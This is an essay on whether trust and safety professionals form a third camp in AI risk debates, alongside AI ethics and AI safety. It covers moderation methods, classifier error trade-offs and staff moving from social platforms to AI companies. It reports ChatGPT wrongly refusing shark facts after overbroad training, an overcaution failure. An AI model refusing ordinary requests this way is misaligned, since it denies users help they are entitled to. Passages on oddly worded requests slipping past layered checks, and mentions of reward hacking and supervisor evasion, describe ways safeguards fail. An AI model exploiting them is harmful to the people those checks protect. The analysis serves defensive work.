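# Trust and safety professionals as a third constituency in debates about AI risk

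## What a third constituency would be

Trust and safety professionals at online services set rules for content and conduct, find breaches, act on them and help the people harmed. They deal with child abuse, fraud, harassment, election interference and violent extremism, and many now work on AI products. Debates about AI risk are usually between people worried about harm that AI systems already do and people worried about catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. Accounts of these debates seldom mention trust and safety professionals. Whether they are a third constituency depends on how one defines the field, the two existing camps and a constituency.

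### The field and its history

The most widely used definition of trust and safety comes from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a consortium of technology companies. *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report that Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned from Deloitte, gives the short version, in which trust and safety is the part of an online service's operations concerned with "understanding and addressing the harmful content or conduct associated with that service". A longer version in the Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) lists the aims as managing risks to users and others, reducing abuse, advocating for users' rights and protecting "brand safety", roughly the company's reputation. The last two aims can conflict, and a professional employed by the company has to serve both.

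The double name has a commercial origin. David Sullivan, the partnership's executive director, says in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (Tews, 2026) that early teams at companies like eBay had to assure buyers that a seller was reliable. Trust and safety professionals review what users post, which is called content moderation, but they also write policy, investigate incidents, answer requests from police and assess new products before launch. Companies outside social media need this work too. Dating companies have to consider intimate images and users' locations, and ride-hailing companies have to consider assaults in cars.

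Network administrators and volunteers did this work on the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s, before anyone called it trust and safety. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the phrase to at least 1999, with eBay as an early user. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required companies operating in the United States to set up formal procedures for copyright complaints, and legal risks of this kind helped move companies from improvised decisions to dedicated departments. From about 2004, as social media grew, companies wrote their rules centrally and enforced them with software and large numbers of moderators, many of whom worked for contractors in lower-wage countries.

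Companies kept most of this confidential. *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan) gives several reasons: staff faced threats, companies did not want to teach abusers their methods, and nobody was sure how much firms could coordinate without acting improperly. Newcomers learned from mentors or in conversations over coffee. That began to change in 2018, when practitioners shared data about their work at a public conference. A professional association followed in 2020, a peer-reviewed journal in 2021 and an annual conference, TrustCon, in 2022. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 people attended the July 2026 meeting.

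Blackwell reports that the association puts the number of trust and safety professionals worldwide at more than 100,000. They include lawyers, engineers, social workers and former police officers. The 26 leaders whom Deloitte interviewed for DSIT ran operations of 10 to 40,000 people, including outsourced moderators. "Trust and safety" remains an American industry term. Legislators and advocacy groups often discuss the same harms as "platform governance" or "platform accountability", which is one reason an outsider can follow the subject for years without coming across the people who do the work.

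### The two camps

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who focus on bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and concentrated power in AI systems already in use. A typical case is a hiring system that marks down applicants from one group because it learned from past decisions that did the same. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this tradition to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members tend to blame the institutions that build and use a system as well as the software, so they ask whose interests the system serves. They favour regulation, outside scrutiny and giving the people affected a say in design.

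Members of the AI safety camp stress catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and the loss of human control over it. Roytburg and Miller begin the camp's history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be disastrous for humanity. Later researchers turned this worry into technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Another is how to supervise a system whose work people can no longer check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, has shaped the camp's priorities.

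The two sides clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also sharp criticism from researchers who thought it focused on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the criticisms each side makes of the other. Ethics researchers accuse the safety camp of diverting money and attention from present harms. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and that fixing only today's algorithmic harms may achieve little if a far greater disaster follows.

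Bristow and colleagues nonetheless call the binary false. They grant that the two sides differ deeply on some questions, especially how likely anyone is to build an AI system that escapes control. But the sides overlap, each has internal disagreements, and they support many of the same policies. Many people also hold views that fit neither stereotype. The labels are misleading too, because using "safety" to refer only to human extinction excludes harms such as an arrest caused by a biased policing tool.

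In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between safety and ethics research. They took 6,442 papers from twelve AI and language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted them with one list of safety terms and one of ethics terms, and mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The separation is far from total, though. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had work that matched terms from both lists, which is roughly what Bristow and colleagues would expect. A method that starts from two lists of terms also cannot identify a third community, especially one whose members work mainly inside companies and not at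 academic conferences.

### Three teams in one company

David Sullivan gives the clearest statement of a three-way picture in an October 2025 podcast, *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). The host, Kevin Frazier, asked him what one piece of advice he would give Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or the head of any similar company. Sullivan talked about bureaucratic politics.

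Such a company, he said, probably has many people working on the safety of its frontier model, its most capable system. They share a certain training and think about a certain set of risks, which Frazier described as catastrophic and existential. The company also has responsible AI staff, who come from work on automated prediction and decision-making and care about bias, accountability and transparency. Its trust and safety teams monitor how people use a product, enforce the rules and improve them over time. Sullivan suspected that AI companies undervalue trust and safety work because they hope to avoid social media's mistakes by getting everything right at the outset. He complained that these teams don't talk to each other enough, and that they get too little attention when the company decides its policies.

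Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that can hold long spoken conversations. Its frontier safety staff might test whether the model can help someone make a weapon or can evade its supervisors. Responsible AI staff might check whether it understands some accents worse than others. Trust and safety staff would want to know how a fraudster could use it to impersonate a bank, how the company would notice, and what would then happen to the fraudster's account.

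Frontier safety and responsible AI correspond roughly to the two public camps, while trust and safety belongs to neither. Sullivan has a stake in this account because he runs a trust and safety body, and he offered an impression without counting companies. But others have described parts of the same division. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, treat responsible AI as work on the design and training of systems, and trust and safety as the operational practice that complements it. They add that many of the jobs are similar, so the boundary is less sharp than an organisation chart suggests. A whole session at the 2024 TrustCon dealt with the gap between the two. Callegari (2024), in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, warns that an AI team assembling data may not know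 the established procedures for handling illegal material.

Magid reports that Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation and chairs the professional association, argued at the 2026 conference that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety, not a new discipline. If she is right, the two are one long-standing profession working on a new product, and counting three groups is a mistake. Sullivan's account also leaves a gap, because he was describing teams inside a firm, and a team can exist without having any presence outside it.

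### Four tests

A constituency is a group with a shared outlook, its own institutions, distinct positions and a recognisable part in public debate. A group may meet some of these criteria easily and others only barely.

*Shared outlook.* Members should reason in broadly similar ways about what counts as harm, what evidence matters and what to do first. They need not agree on every case, any more than AI ethicists do. Even this standard is hard for trust and safety to meet. When the partnership consulted the public on its glossary, CELE, an Argentine academic centre for the study of free expression, objected that the term "trust and safety" merely groups certain practices inside private corporations, and doubted that it reflected any broad consensus on shared concerns. Badiei and colleagues, who wrote about the glossary for the partnership, conceded that there is no such consensus on many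 of the field's concerns, especially across countries.

The group needs its own institutions, which must outlast any one employer and let members train newcomers, argue with each other and settle standards. Who funds these institutions and who can speak through them matter as much as how many there are.

*Distinct positions on AI risk.* Besides expertise, members must hold views about which risks matter, or what to do about them, that neither camp already holds. Sullivan offered a possible example when he told Frazier and colleagues that constant talk about models is a distraction, because people meet AI through products, and better features and incentives there can make them safer. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta and was on the same podcast, agreed only in part. He thought that a fault such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users was better dealt with in the model itself.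 Two people with long experience in the field and the same concern for users can therefore disagree about how to protect them.

A third constituency would have to take part in public debate, with members who speak as members and others who recognise and answer them. Knowledge that stays inside a company does not count, however good it is. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) that he had waited more than half a year for even one leader in the field to protest publicly against the industry's cutbacks, and was still waiting. Academics have done little to make up for this silence. Knittel and Menking's *Bridging Theory & Practice* reviewed 75 scholarly works on online harassment and cyberbullying and found that researchers studied users and public posts but rarely asked the professionals for their own views.

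These tests distinguish a constituency from an occupation, a company department and a campaign. People in an occupation do the same job but may have no views in common. A department has a common purpose, but executives set that purpose and can shrink or abolish the department. When Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, for example, he cut nearly a third of its trust and safety team. A campaign has a public voice and a definite demand, but its supporters may share nothing beyond that demand and may stop organizing once they win it.

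Front-line moderators are a useful test case, partly because outsiders often mistake them for the whole field, though most trust and safety professionals do other work. Blackwell describes the typical outsourced moderator as someone who reviews hundreds of items a day for low pay, decides each in seconds and has to memorise rules that keep changing. These conditions could well produce a shared outlook, and a moderators' union would be an institution of their own. Journalists and scholars have written about moderators at length, so the public debate includes them, although non-disclosure agreements make it hard for them to speak for themselves. They fall furthest short on having distinct positions. Their best-known grievances concern pay, workload and exposure to disturbing material. The AI ethics camp already counts the mistreatment of workers among its main concerns, so it would welcome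 a moderator who spoke up about AI on those grounds as an ally.

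## How trust and safety professionals define, find and act on harm

Trust and safety teams at very different companies follow much the same routine. They name a harm, write a rule against it, look for breaches, review what they find, act, hear appeals, measure how much harm remains and revise the rule. If the field has a shared outlook, it should show in this routine, because people who disagree about particular cases still follow the same steps. Bullying is a good example because hardly anyone defends it, yet an outsider often can't tell it from a joke.

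### From a harm to a rule

*Introduction to Trust and Safety*, Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn's draft textbook for a Stanford course, distinguishes the field from computer security. A hacker makes a system do something its engineers never intended, while abuse is the "technically correct" use of a product to cause harm. If a service stores a cruel message accurately and delivers it to the right person, nothing has malfunctioned, but the recipient is still hurt. The Russian operatives who posed as Americans on Facebook around the 2016 election also used accounts and groups as Facebook had designed them to be used. Engineers can't fix such problems the way they would fix a bug.

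Because no team can deal with every harm at once, Stamos and colleagues advise companies to prioritize harms by how severe they are, how common they are and how far the company's own product is responsible for them. They think this works better than responding to whatever the press or politicians are angry about. Bullying, for example, would rank high on a service that lets strangers message teenagers and low on one for editing spreadsheets. But they say companies often spend most of their time on problems in the languages their executives speak, so serious harm elsewhere goes unaddressed.

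The next step is to write the rule. The principle "Don't be cruel" makes a poor rule because two reviewers will apply it differently. Policy staff therefore look for things a reviewer can see, such as particular words, the target's age or whether the target is a public figure. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gives the example of a woman who greets a close friend online with the word "slut", which may bother neither of them. The same greeting from a stranger, or from several people at once, can do harm. Meta's rule banned the word whatever the sender's intent, so the company accepted that it would sometimes remove a harmless joke. The policy also has exceptions that make it fairer but harder to apply. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it gives minors extra protection and allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private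 individuals.

Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Some described the difficulty of writing a rule that is broad enough for many cases but specific enough for a large workforce, or a piece of software, to follow. One interviewee worried about people who reclaim a slur used against them and people who post screenshots of abuse they have received. A reviewer who looks only for forbidden words will punish both groups, even though they are the targets of the abuse.

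### Finding, reviewing and acting on breaches

Companies find breaches through user reports and software. The simplest software looks for copies. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees recalled the execution videos that the Islamic State group circulated around 2014 and 2015. Staff would take one down and someone else would upload it again. He said a thousand people could not have caught every copy, and the team asked its engineers for a tool that could find all matching images and videos.

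Copy-matching is much less useful against bullying, where the words vary and their meaning depends on who sends them to whom. Companies can train a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, to pick out likely insults. But Meta says bullying is harder for software to detect than other violations, so it also relies on people to report it. Reports are not fully reliable, since some victims stay silent and some users report people just because they dislike them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the reports that reviewers confirmed and the amount of rule-breaking content that users saw.

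Reviewers have to prioritize reports rather than simply take them in order of arrival. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compared the company's queue to emergency-room triage, where staff see the most critical patients first. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff in autumn 2020 at a mid-sized chat service, which they gave the pseudonym FanBase. The company expected established moderators to handle 500 reports a week, which leaves under five minutes for each in a 40-hour week.

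A team leader there began by working out whether the user was complaining about a person, a message, an image or a whole chat room, and why. She needed to know this before she could tell what kind of breach to look for. She compared the complaint with a staff-only view that showed the messages in context. For a bullying report, a reviewer working this way would check that the insult was real, see whom it was aimed at and look for earlier messages between the two people. Colleagues often asked each other for second opinions, and nobody was supposed to delete a very large room without one.

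This consultation did not settle every dispute. After the 2020 American election, FanBase's staff had to decide how to handle false claims of fraud in right-wing chat rooms. One analyst, who thought most of the team leaned left, argued that they were being too lenient with these rooms for fear of seeming biased. But the staff also had to consider whether their own politics were making them too emotional. They debated for an hour or two, reached no real conclusion and, as the analyst remembered it, just warned some individual users. FanBase was an unusually supportive employer with an in-house team, so its moderators had far more opportunity to debate such questions than outsourced moderators usually do.

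Once a reviewer has found a breach, the company might remove a single insult, warn someone who repeats it, suspend an account that joins a pile-on, and ban one that exists only to torment somebody. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees thought the team should choose the error it would regret least. He would rather inconvenience one person than expose another to physical harm.

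Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that users can appeal unless there are extreme safety concerns, and that the company restores content it removed wrongly, sometimes without an appeal. A teenager whose joke between friends was removed can get it restored this way. Repeated appeals over the same kind of joke also give policy staff a reason to review the rule. But many people never appeal, so successful appeals are a poor measure of how often reviewers make mistakes.

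### Measuring what remains

A rise in the number of posts a company removes might mean more bullying or better detection, so many companies also estimate prevalence, the share of all views that fall on rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views instead of posts so that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Prevalence includes views of content that nobody reported, that reviewers reached too late or that they wrongly left up.

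Suppose a service has 10 billion views a day. Reviewers label a random sample of 10,000 views and find 5 that break the bullying rule. The estimated prevalence is 0.05 percent, or 5 million views of bullying a day across the service. Because the sample contains only 5 violations, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.016 to 0.12 percent, or from 1.6 million to almost 12 million views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a system that produces such estimates daily. Machine learning guides the sampling, a language model labels the content, and each estimate comes with a margin of error.

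According to Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022), bullying and harassment made up 0.08 percent of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2022. Meta counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, so the figure leaves out much of the bullying that is hard to police.

Measured prevalence can also change without any change in users' behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded a rise in the prevalence of bullying on Facebook and attributed it largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so comparisons between its earlier and later figures will need care.

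A team needs two more measures to judge a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule, and recall is the share of real breaches that the classifier flags. Suppose a service has 1,000 bullying posts, and a classifier flags 900 posts, of which 720 are bullying. Its precision is 720 divided by 900, or 80 percent, and its recall is 720 divided by 1,000, or 72 percent. It has wrongly flagged 180 posts and missed 280. The team can adjust the classifier to flag a post only when the evidence is strong. The table shows what might happen, again with invented numbers.

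| Setting | Posts flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Breaches missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 720 | 180 | 280 | 80% | 72% |
| More cautious | 500 | 475 | 25 | 525 | 95% | 47.5% |

The cautious setting removes fewer innocent people's posts but leaves more victims unprotected. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but with any given classifier, someone has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

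The choice is harder when the harm is rare. If the 1,000 bullying posts sit among 2 million posts in all, the original classifier wrongly flags only about one innocent post in 11,000. If that error rate rose to one in 1,000, which still sounds low, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,000 posts. With recall unchanged, precision would fall to about 26 percent, so nearly three in four flags would be mistakes.

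Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta gets these figures by checking samples of its own decisions, and says that two people may label the same item, with a third settling any disagreement. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one in 10 removals was an error, and that these errors came to less than one in 1,000 of all the content people produced. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so a rate just below one in 1,000 could mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals.

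Recall is harder to measure, because a company has to estimate how much it failed to find. *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, an Engadget article, cites internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen made public. In them, Facebook's researchers estimated that the company could act on only about 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Facebook disputed such claims and pointed to its low prevalence figures. But low prevalence does not rebut low recall, because a company can miss nearly all hate speech and still report low prevalence if hate speech is a tiny share of what people see.

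### Revising the rules

Teams use these measurements, along with appeals and outside criticism, to change their rules and enforcement. In January 2025 Meta set out to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. Meta had also taken down less content, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose.

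Outside researchers found a larger change in abuse aimed at American lawmakers. They counted 15,700 bullying and harassing comments before Meta cut back its automatic removals and 39,900 after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The political mood may also have changed, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase the policy caused. Still, more abuse and fewer wrongful removals are what one would expect when a company gives up some recall for precision. Supporters of the old and new policies could agree on all the measurements and still disagree about which errors matter more.

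### What the method takes for granted

The method works best when harm has an identifiable victim. A reviewer can ask who was hurt, how badly and by whom, and in a bullying case there is usually an answer. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that everyone in the field intends to protect the user, whether from other people, themselves, the company or the government. The reviewer's questions are much harder to apply to a false rumour that makes a million people slightly more cynical, or to a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet.

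Professionals also expect their opponents to adapt. When a company bans a slur, bullies invent another, and staff have to update both the rule and the classifier. An interviewee who had written such rules said that the project "can never be finished", because the world, the company, the technology and the ways people misuse it all keep changing. This helps explain why people in the field consider it so important to monitor a product after launch. They do the same with AI products, although the model itself may generate the harmful content.

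Trust and safety professionals don't expect the error rate to reach zero. They ask how many mistakes a policy will cause, who will suffer from them and whether the alternative would be worse. Doing nothing also causes errors, and the people harmed by those are often harder to see. This reasoning can still sound callous to someone whose account has just been removed by mistake.

Finally, a company that handles millions of cases has to treat like cases alike. On the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Ravi Iyer distinguished bias, where a company draws the line on harm in the wrong place, from inconsistency, where it draws the line in a different place each time. He thought AI could fix inconsistency but not bias, because people disagree about what is harmful and somebody still has to choose where the line goes.

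But a machine that consistently applies a bad rule will repeat the same injustice. Sometimes a good decision depends on a fact that no general rule anticipated. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described content about women driving in Saudi Arabia. Leaving it up would not change the law there but might get a woman killed, so when the woman asked the company to take it down, the staff had to find a way to do it.

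### Rules or design

Iyer's main criticism is that rules miss much of what users experience as harm. At Meta he helped count reports of bullying and views of hate speech. His team could get the numbers fairly low, partly because the company had defined the problem itself, but people kept complaining about things the definitions did not cover. For example, no policy forbids commenting "nice sweater" on a classmate's photo, but if others have mocked her clothes all week, it may be the cruellest comment she gets that day. A reviewer who doesn't know that history can easily miss the harm. The Center for Media at Risk (2023), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise notes that online harms often accumulate over time.

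Iyer thinks better definitions would not solve the problem. He pointed out that people often stir up hatred by publicising a real crime and using it to smear the criminal's whole ethnic or religious group. Such a report may be accurate and contain no slur, so a rule broad enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary news.

He would rather change the design of the product. A service can make accounts private by default, limit how many strangers a new user may contact and be more careful about whom it suggests as a friend. It can also stop recommending entire categories of content it knows it moderates badly. These changes prevent some bullying without anyone deciding whether a particular remark was sarcastic.

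To find out whether they work, Iyer would ask users if someone had bullied them. He admitted that surveys are imperfect, but thought they measured harm much more accurately than counts of policy violations do. Regulators in Australia and Britain already survey people about their online experiences, and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, compares what young people report on different platforms.

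Iyer is right about what the rules miss, but surveys and design changes can't replace the rules. A survey might show that a platform has twice as much bullying as its rival, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which comment to remove. Some respondents will call fair criticism bullying. A limit on messages from new accounts does nothing about a bully who has known the victim for years. A company that took Iyer's advice would still need somebody to handle reports.

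David Sullivan, on the same podcast, agreed with much of this but worried about legislators turning design advice into a fixed checklist. A company might remove infinite scroll from its feed and declare its users safe while its next product harmed them in some new way. For example, he said it was unclear whether the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law, would have dealt with the problems children were having with chatbots, even if Congress had passed it a year or two earlier.

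Iyer answered that the evidence, though incomplete, is already enough to consider limits for children. Psychologists create a feeling of friendship in the laboratory by having people share personal stories and say how much they like each other, and chatbots have learned to do the same things. Sullivan agreed again but still wanted the law to stay flexible, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about legislation. Bullying rules also go out of date, but companies can rewrite them, sometimes within days of a new slur appearing, while legislatures can seldom move that fast.

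### Whom the work protects

Two interview studies seem to disagree about what trust and safety professionals are trying to do. Shulruff and Menking found that a desire to protect users and make the world safer was by far the most common motive. Their interviewees also enjoyed hard problems and admired their colleagues. Denyer Willis (2023), in *'Trust and safety'*, drew on 64 interviews and observation of a group with members from several companies. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, that study found that the professionals focused primarily on protecting their companies.

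Shulruff and Menking's choice of interviewees may explain part of the difference. They recruited people for a history of the field at professional events and through personal referrals between June 2023 and July 2024. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees had at least ten years' experience, most had been managers or directors, and all but two still worked in technology. Such a group would probably include few people who had quit in disgust. The interviewers also came from a non-profit within the field and showed participants a draft of the paper. This doesn't mean that anyone was insincere, and the interviews include some unflattering remarks. One person said they were there "as a mercenary". Another started out as an idealist but concluded that the company did good only as long as it helped the business.

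The different questions the studies asked probably explain more. Shulruff and Menking asked people why they had wanted to work in trust and safety and what people in the field had in common. Denyer Willis asked how and why companies had built their own means of protection. Denyer Willis argues that no dominant authority provides security on the internet, so companies have to protect commerce themselves, much as the walls of a fortified market town once did. That explains why a company pays for trust and safety work, whatever the person doing it hopes to achieve. Someone who sincerely wants to protect buyers from fraud may work for a marketplace that protects them because frightened buyers stop spending.

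The two aims conflict when protecting users costs the company money, and then it matters who decides. Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, found that these teams often have a vision that sets them apart from the rest of the industry, but lack the visibility, resources and authority to act on it. If so, professionals' motives are a weak guide to what their employers will do. Interviews about motives also can't show how the professionals themselves behave in such conflicts. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both sets of questions and then follow their decisions when the two aims conflict.

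## The move from social platforms into AI companies

Some of the people who wrote and enforced social media's rules now do the same for chatbots. A handful of documented careers show how the field's methods reached AI companies, but not how many other people made the move.

### The people

Dave Willner's career spans most of the field's modern history. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, he started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords. He then joined its original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them. He left in 2013 and joined Airbnb two years later to build its community policy team. He began consulting for OpenAI in 2021 and then became its first head of trust and safety.

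Willner left that job in July 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reports that he cited the job's effect on his family life, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, temporarily took over his team. He went on to a fellowship at Stanford, where he studied how language models could moderate content, and co-founded Zentropi with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run Meta's civic integrity work. Zentropi sells software that applies content rules, so Willner now has a commercial interest in what he says about such software.

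Colleen Mearn worked on terrorism cases as an FBI analyst before moving into trust and safety, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. At YouTube she led policy and enforcement on dangerous content and medical misinformation, and at Clubhouse, a live-audio app, she built the moderation procedures. She now heads enforcement and operations in Anthropic's Safeguards organisation.

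Ryan Beiermeister came to OpenAI from Meta and Palantir, LatestLY reports, and ran the product policy team, which writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had told colleagues she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The public learned of her objection only after she had left, which shows that a senior policy specialist can disagree with her employer about a major product without the disagreement reaching public debate at the time.

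### How companies divide the work

Anthropic lists its Safeguards jobs under "Trust & Safety", and the duties resemble those at social platforms. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safeguards* describes building systems that detect abuse, act on some of it automatically and send other cases to analysts. For this job, Anthropic prefers candidates who have worked on spam, fraud or similar problems. Another advertisement, *Enforcement Operations Lead*, describes a manager who runs outside content-moderation contractors, oversees the review of user reports and prepares enforcement figures for regulators.

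The policy work is more of a mix of old and new concerns. The manager described in Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* would lead teams for child safety, radicalisation and election integrity, which are old concerns of social platforms. The manager would also be responsible for users' well-being and for harmful manipulation, where the danger may come from what the chatbot itself says. The manager would help set the limits, but a separate alignment training team "owns Claude's character", meaning the values and manner that Anthropic trains into its model.

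The advertisements also put more emphasis on trust and safety experience for the operations job, which calls for at least five years in trust and safety operations, moderation or a related field. For the policy job, trust and safety is one of several welcome backgrounds, along with academia, clinical practice, civil society and government. Anthropic therefore seems to regard the experience as nearly essential for running reviews but merely useful for setting policy. The advertisements show which skills the company wants to hire, but not who holds power, for example who prevails when a policy manager wants to delay a launch.

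At OpenAI, the product policy team writes usage rules, while a group called safety systems works more directly on the model. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems from 2024, worked on training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and that Heidecke was leaving. It was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. This may give safety staff more influence over training, but their boss is also responsible for the research they may need to slow down.

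A month later OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Within eight months the company had lost its heads of product policy, safety systems and ethics. These jobs correspond roughly to the three teams that David Sullivan described, so the departures were not limited to trust and safety leaders.

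### From posts to answers

In the essay *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team writes that the job felt like fifteen years of social media's moderation decisions squeezed into a very short time. Much of what moderators knew from social media still applied, including how people disguise forbidden words.

The methods carry over less well. A social platform can host an unpleasant post but refuse to recommend it to strangers or let anyone pay to promote it. A chatbot doesn't have these separate stages, because the model produces the content, chooses what to put first and suggests what to discuss next, all in one answer.

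Trust and safety teams at AI companies also lack some of the best evidence they had on social media. There, a misinformation classifier could rely mostly on how fast a post spread and whether a group of accounts was pushing it, and very little on the post's words. Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, so there is no sharing to observe. Companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they depend much more on what people write. They also get less help from user reports. The target of a bullying post can report it, but someone whose stalker is asking a chatbot for advice doesn't know the conversation exists.

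The company's responsibility also changes, because its own model generates the text. A fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. A federal judge declined to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's responses, and the case settled in early 2026. Higher courts have not yet decided when AI companies are liable for their models' output.

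The essayist sees an opportunity here. Social media companies spent years arguing over which posts to remove. A chatbot company has no post to take down, so it has to ask what a good answer would be, and it can bring in doctors, teachers or other experts to help decide. That approach is better for someone who asks about a frightening medical symptom. But the company still has to decide whether to help with a phishing email, and a person who is refused will feel much as a user does when their post is removed.

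Training a model to answer well also depends on sorting content, Willner (2024) told a Harvard audience in *moderating AI and moderating with AI*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If they judge inconsistently or the instructions are too crude, the model learns the resulting mistakes. Willner said ChatGPT at first refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence and it applied the lesson far too broadly. A successful appeal can restore one post wrongly removed from a social platform, but a training mistake like this affects everyone who asks about sharks until the company corrects the model.

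### One request, four checks

If a man uploads a colleague's photograph to an AI image tool and asks it to show her without clothes, a company can try to stop him at four points.

Moderation can start with the request, when a classifier checks whether the user's words break a rule. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes such a classifier for a rule that protects real people in existing photographs. It recognises euphemisms, hypothetical questions and several languages, and it ignores requests to create a new image of a fictional character because the rule doesn't cover them.

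If the request gets past the classifier, the model itself may still refuse, because the company has trained it to. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about how to apply them.

If the model complies, another classifier can examine the image before the man receives it. OpenAI uses an internal system called Safety Reasoner to check images and Sora 2 videos step by step as its models generate them. Text services often show an answer while the check is still running, because most answers are harmless and users dislike waiting. A user may see part of a bad answer before the service withdraws it.

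Finally, the company can review the account. One blocked request might lead to a warning, while fifty requests with photographs of different women would justify a ban. Anthropic's engineering advertisement also mentions passing patterns of abuse to researchers so they can train the model to be more resistant. Like a social platform, an AI company can ban the man and improve its classifier, but it can also change how its model responds to the next person who tries.

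Several checks can be much stronger than one if they fail on different requests. Suppose that, tested separately, the input check misses 10 percent of these requests, the model complies with 5 percent and the output check misses 10 percent. If the failures were unrelated, only one request in 2,000 would get past all three. In practice, a request worded strangely enough to get past the input check may well get the model to comply too. If the same requests defeated all three, as many as one in 20 would succeed.

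*Speed-Running Content Moderation* recommends that companies put most of their effort into training. The input check would mainly help the model understand the user's situation, and the output check would catch rare failures. That makes sense for a question about a dangerous dose of medicine, which could come from a nurse or from someone in crisis, but less sense for the undressing request, which has almost no innocent explanation and is easy to block at the start. The essayist also works for Forum AI, which evaluates models' answers and so has an interest in this emphasis. The essay's three layers leave out account review, the part of the process that trust and safety professionals know best.

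### Classifiers that read the rules

Engineers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled, and it learns what the forbidden ones have in common. The rule itself is not part of the training data, so when the company changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier, which can take months.

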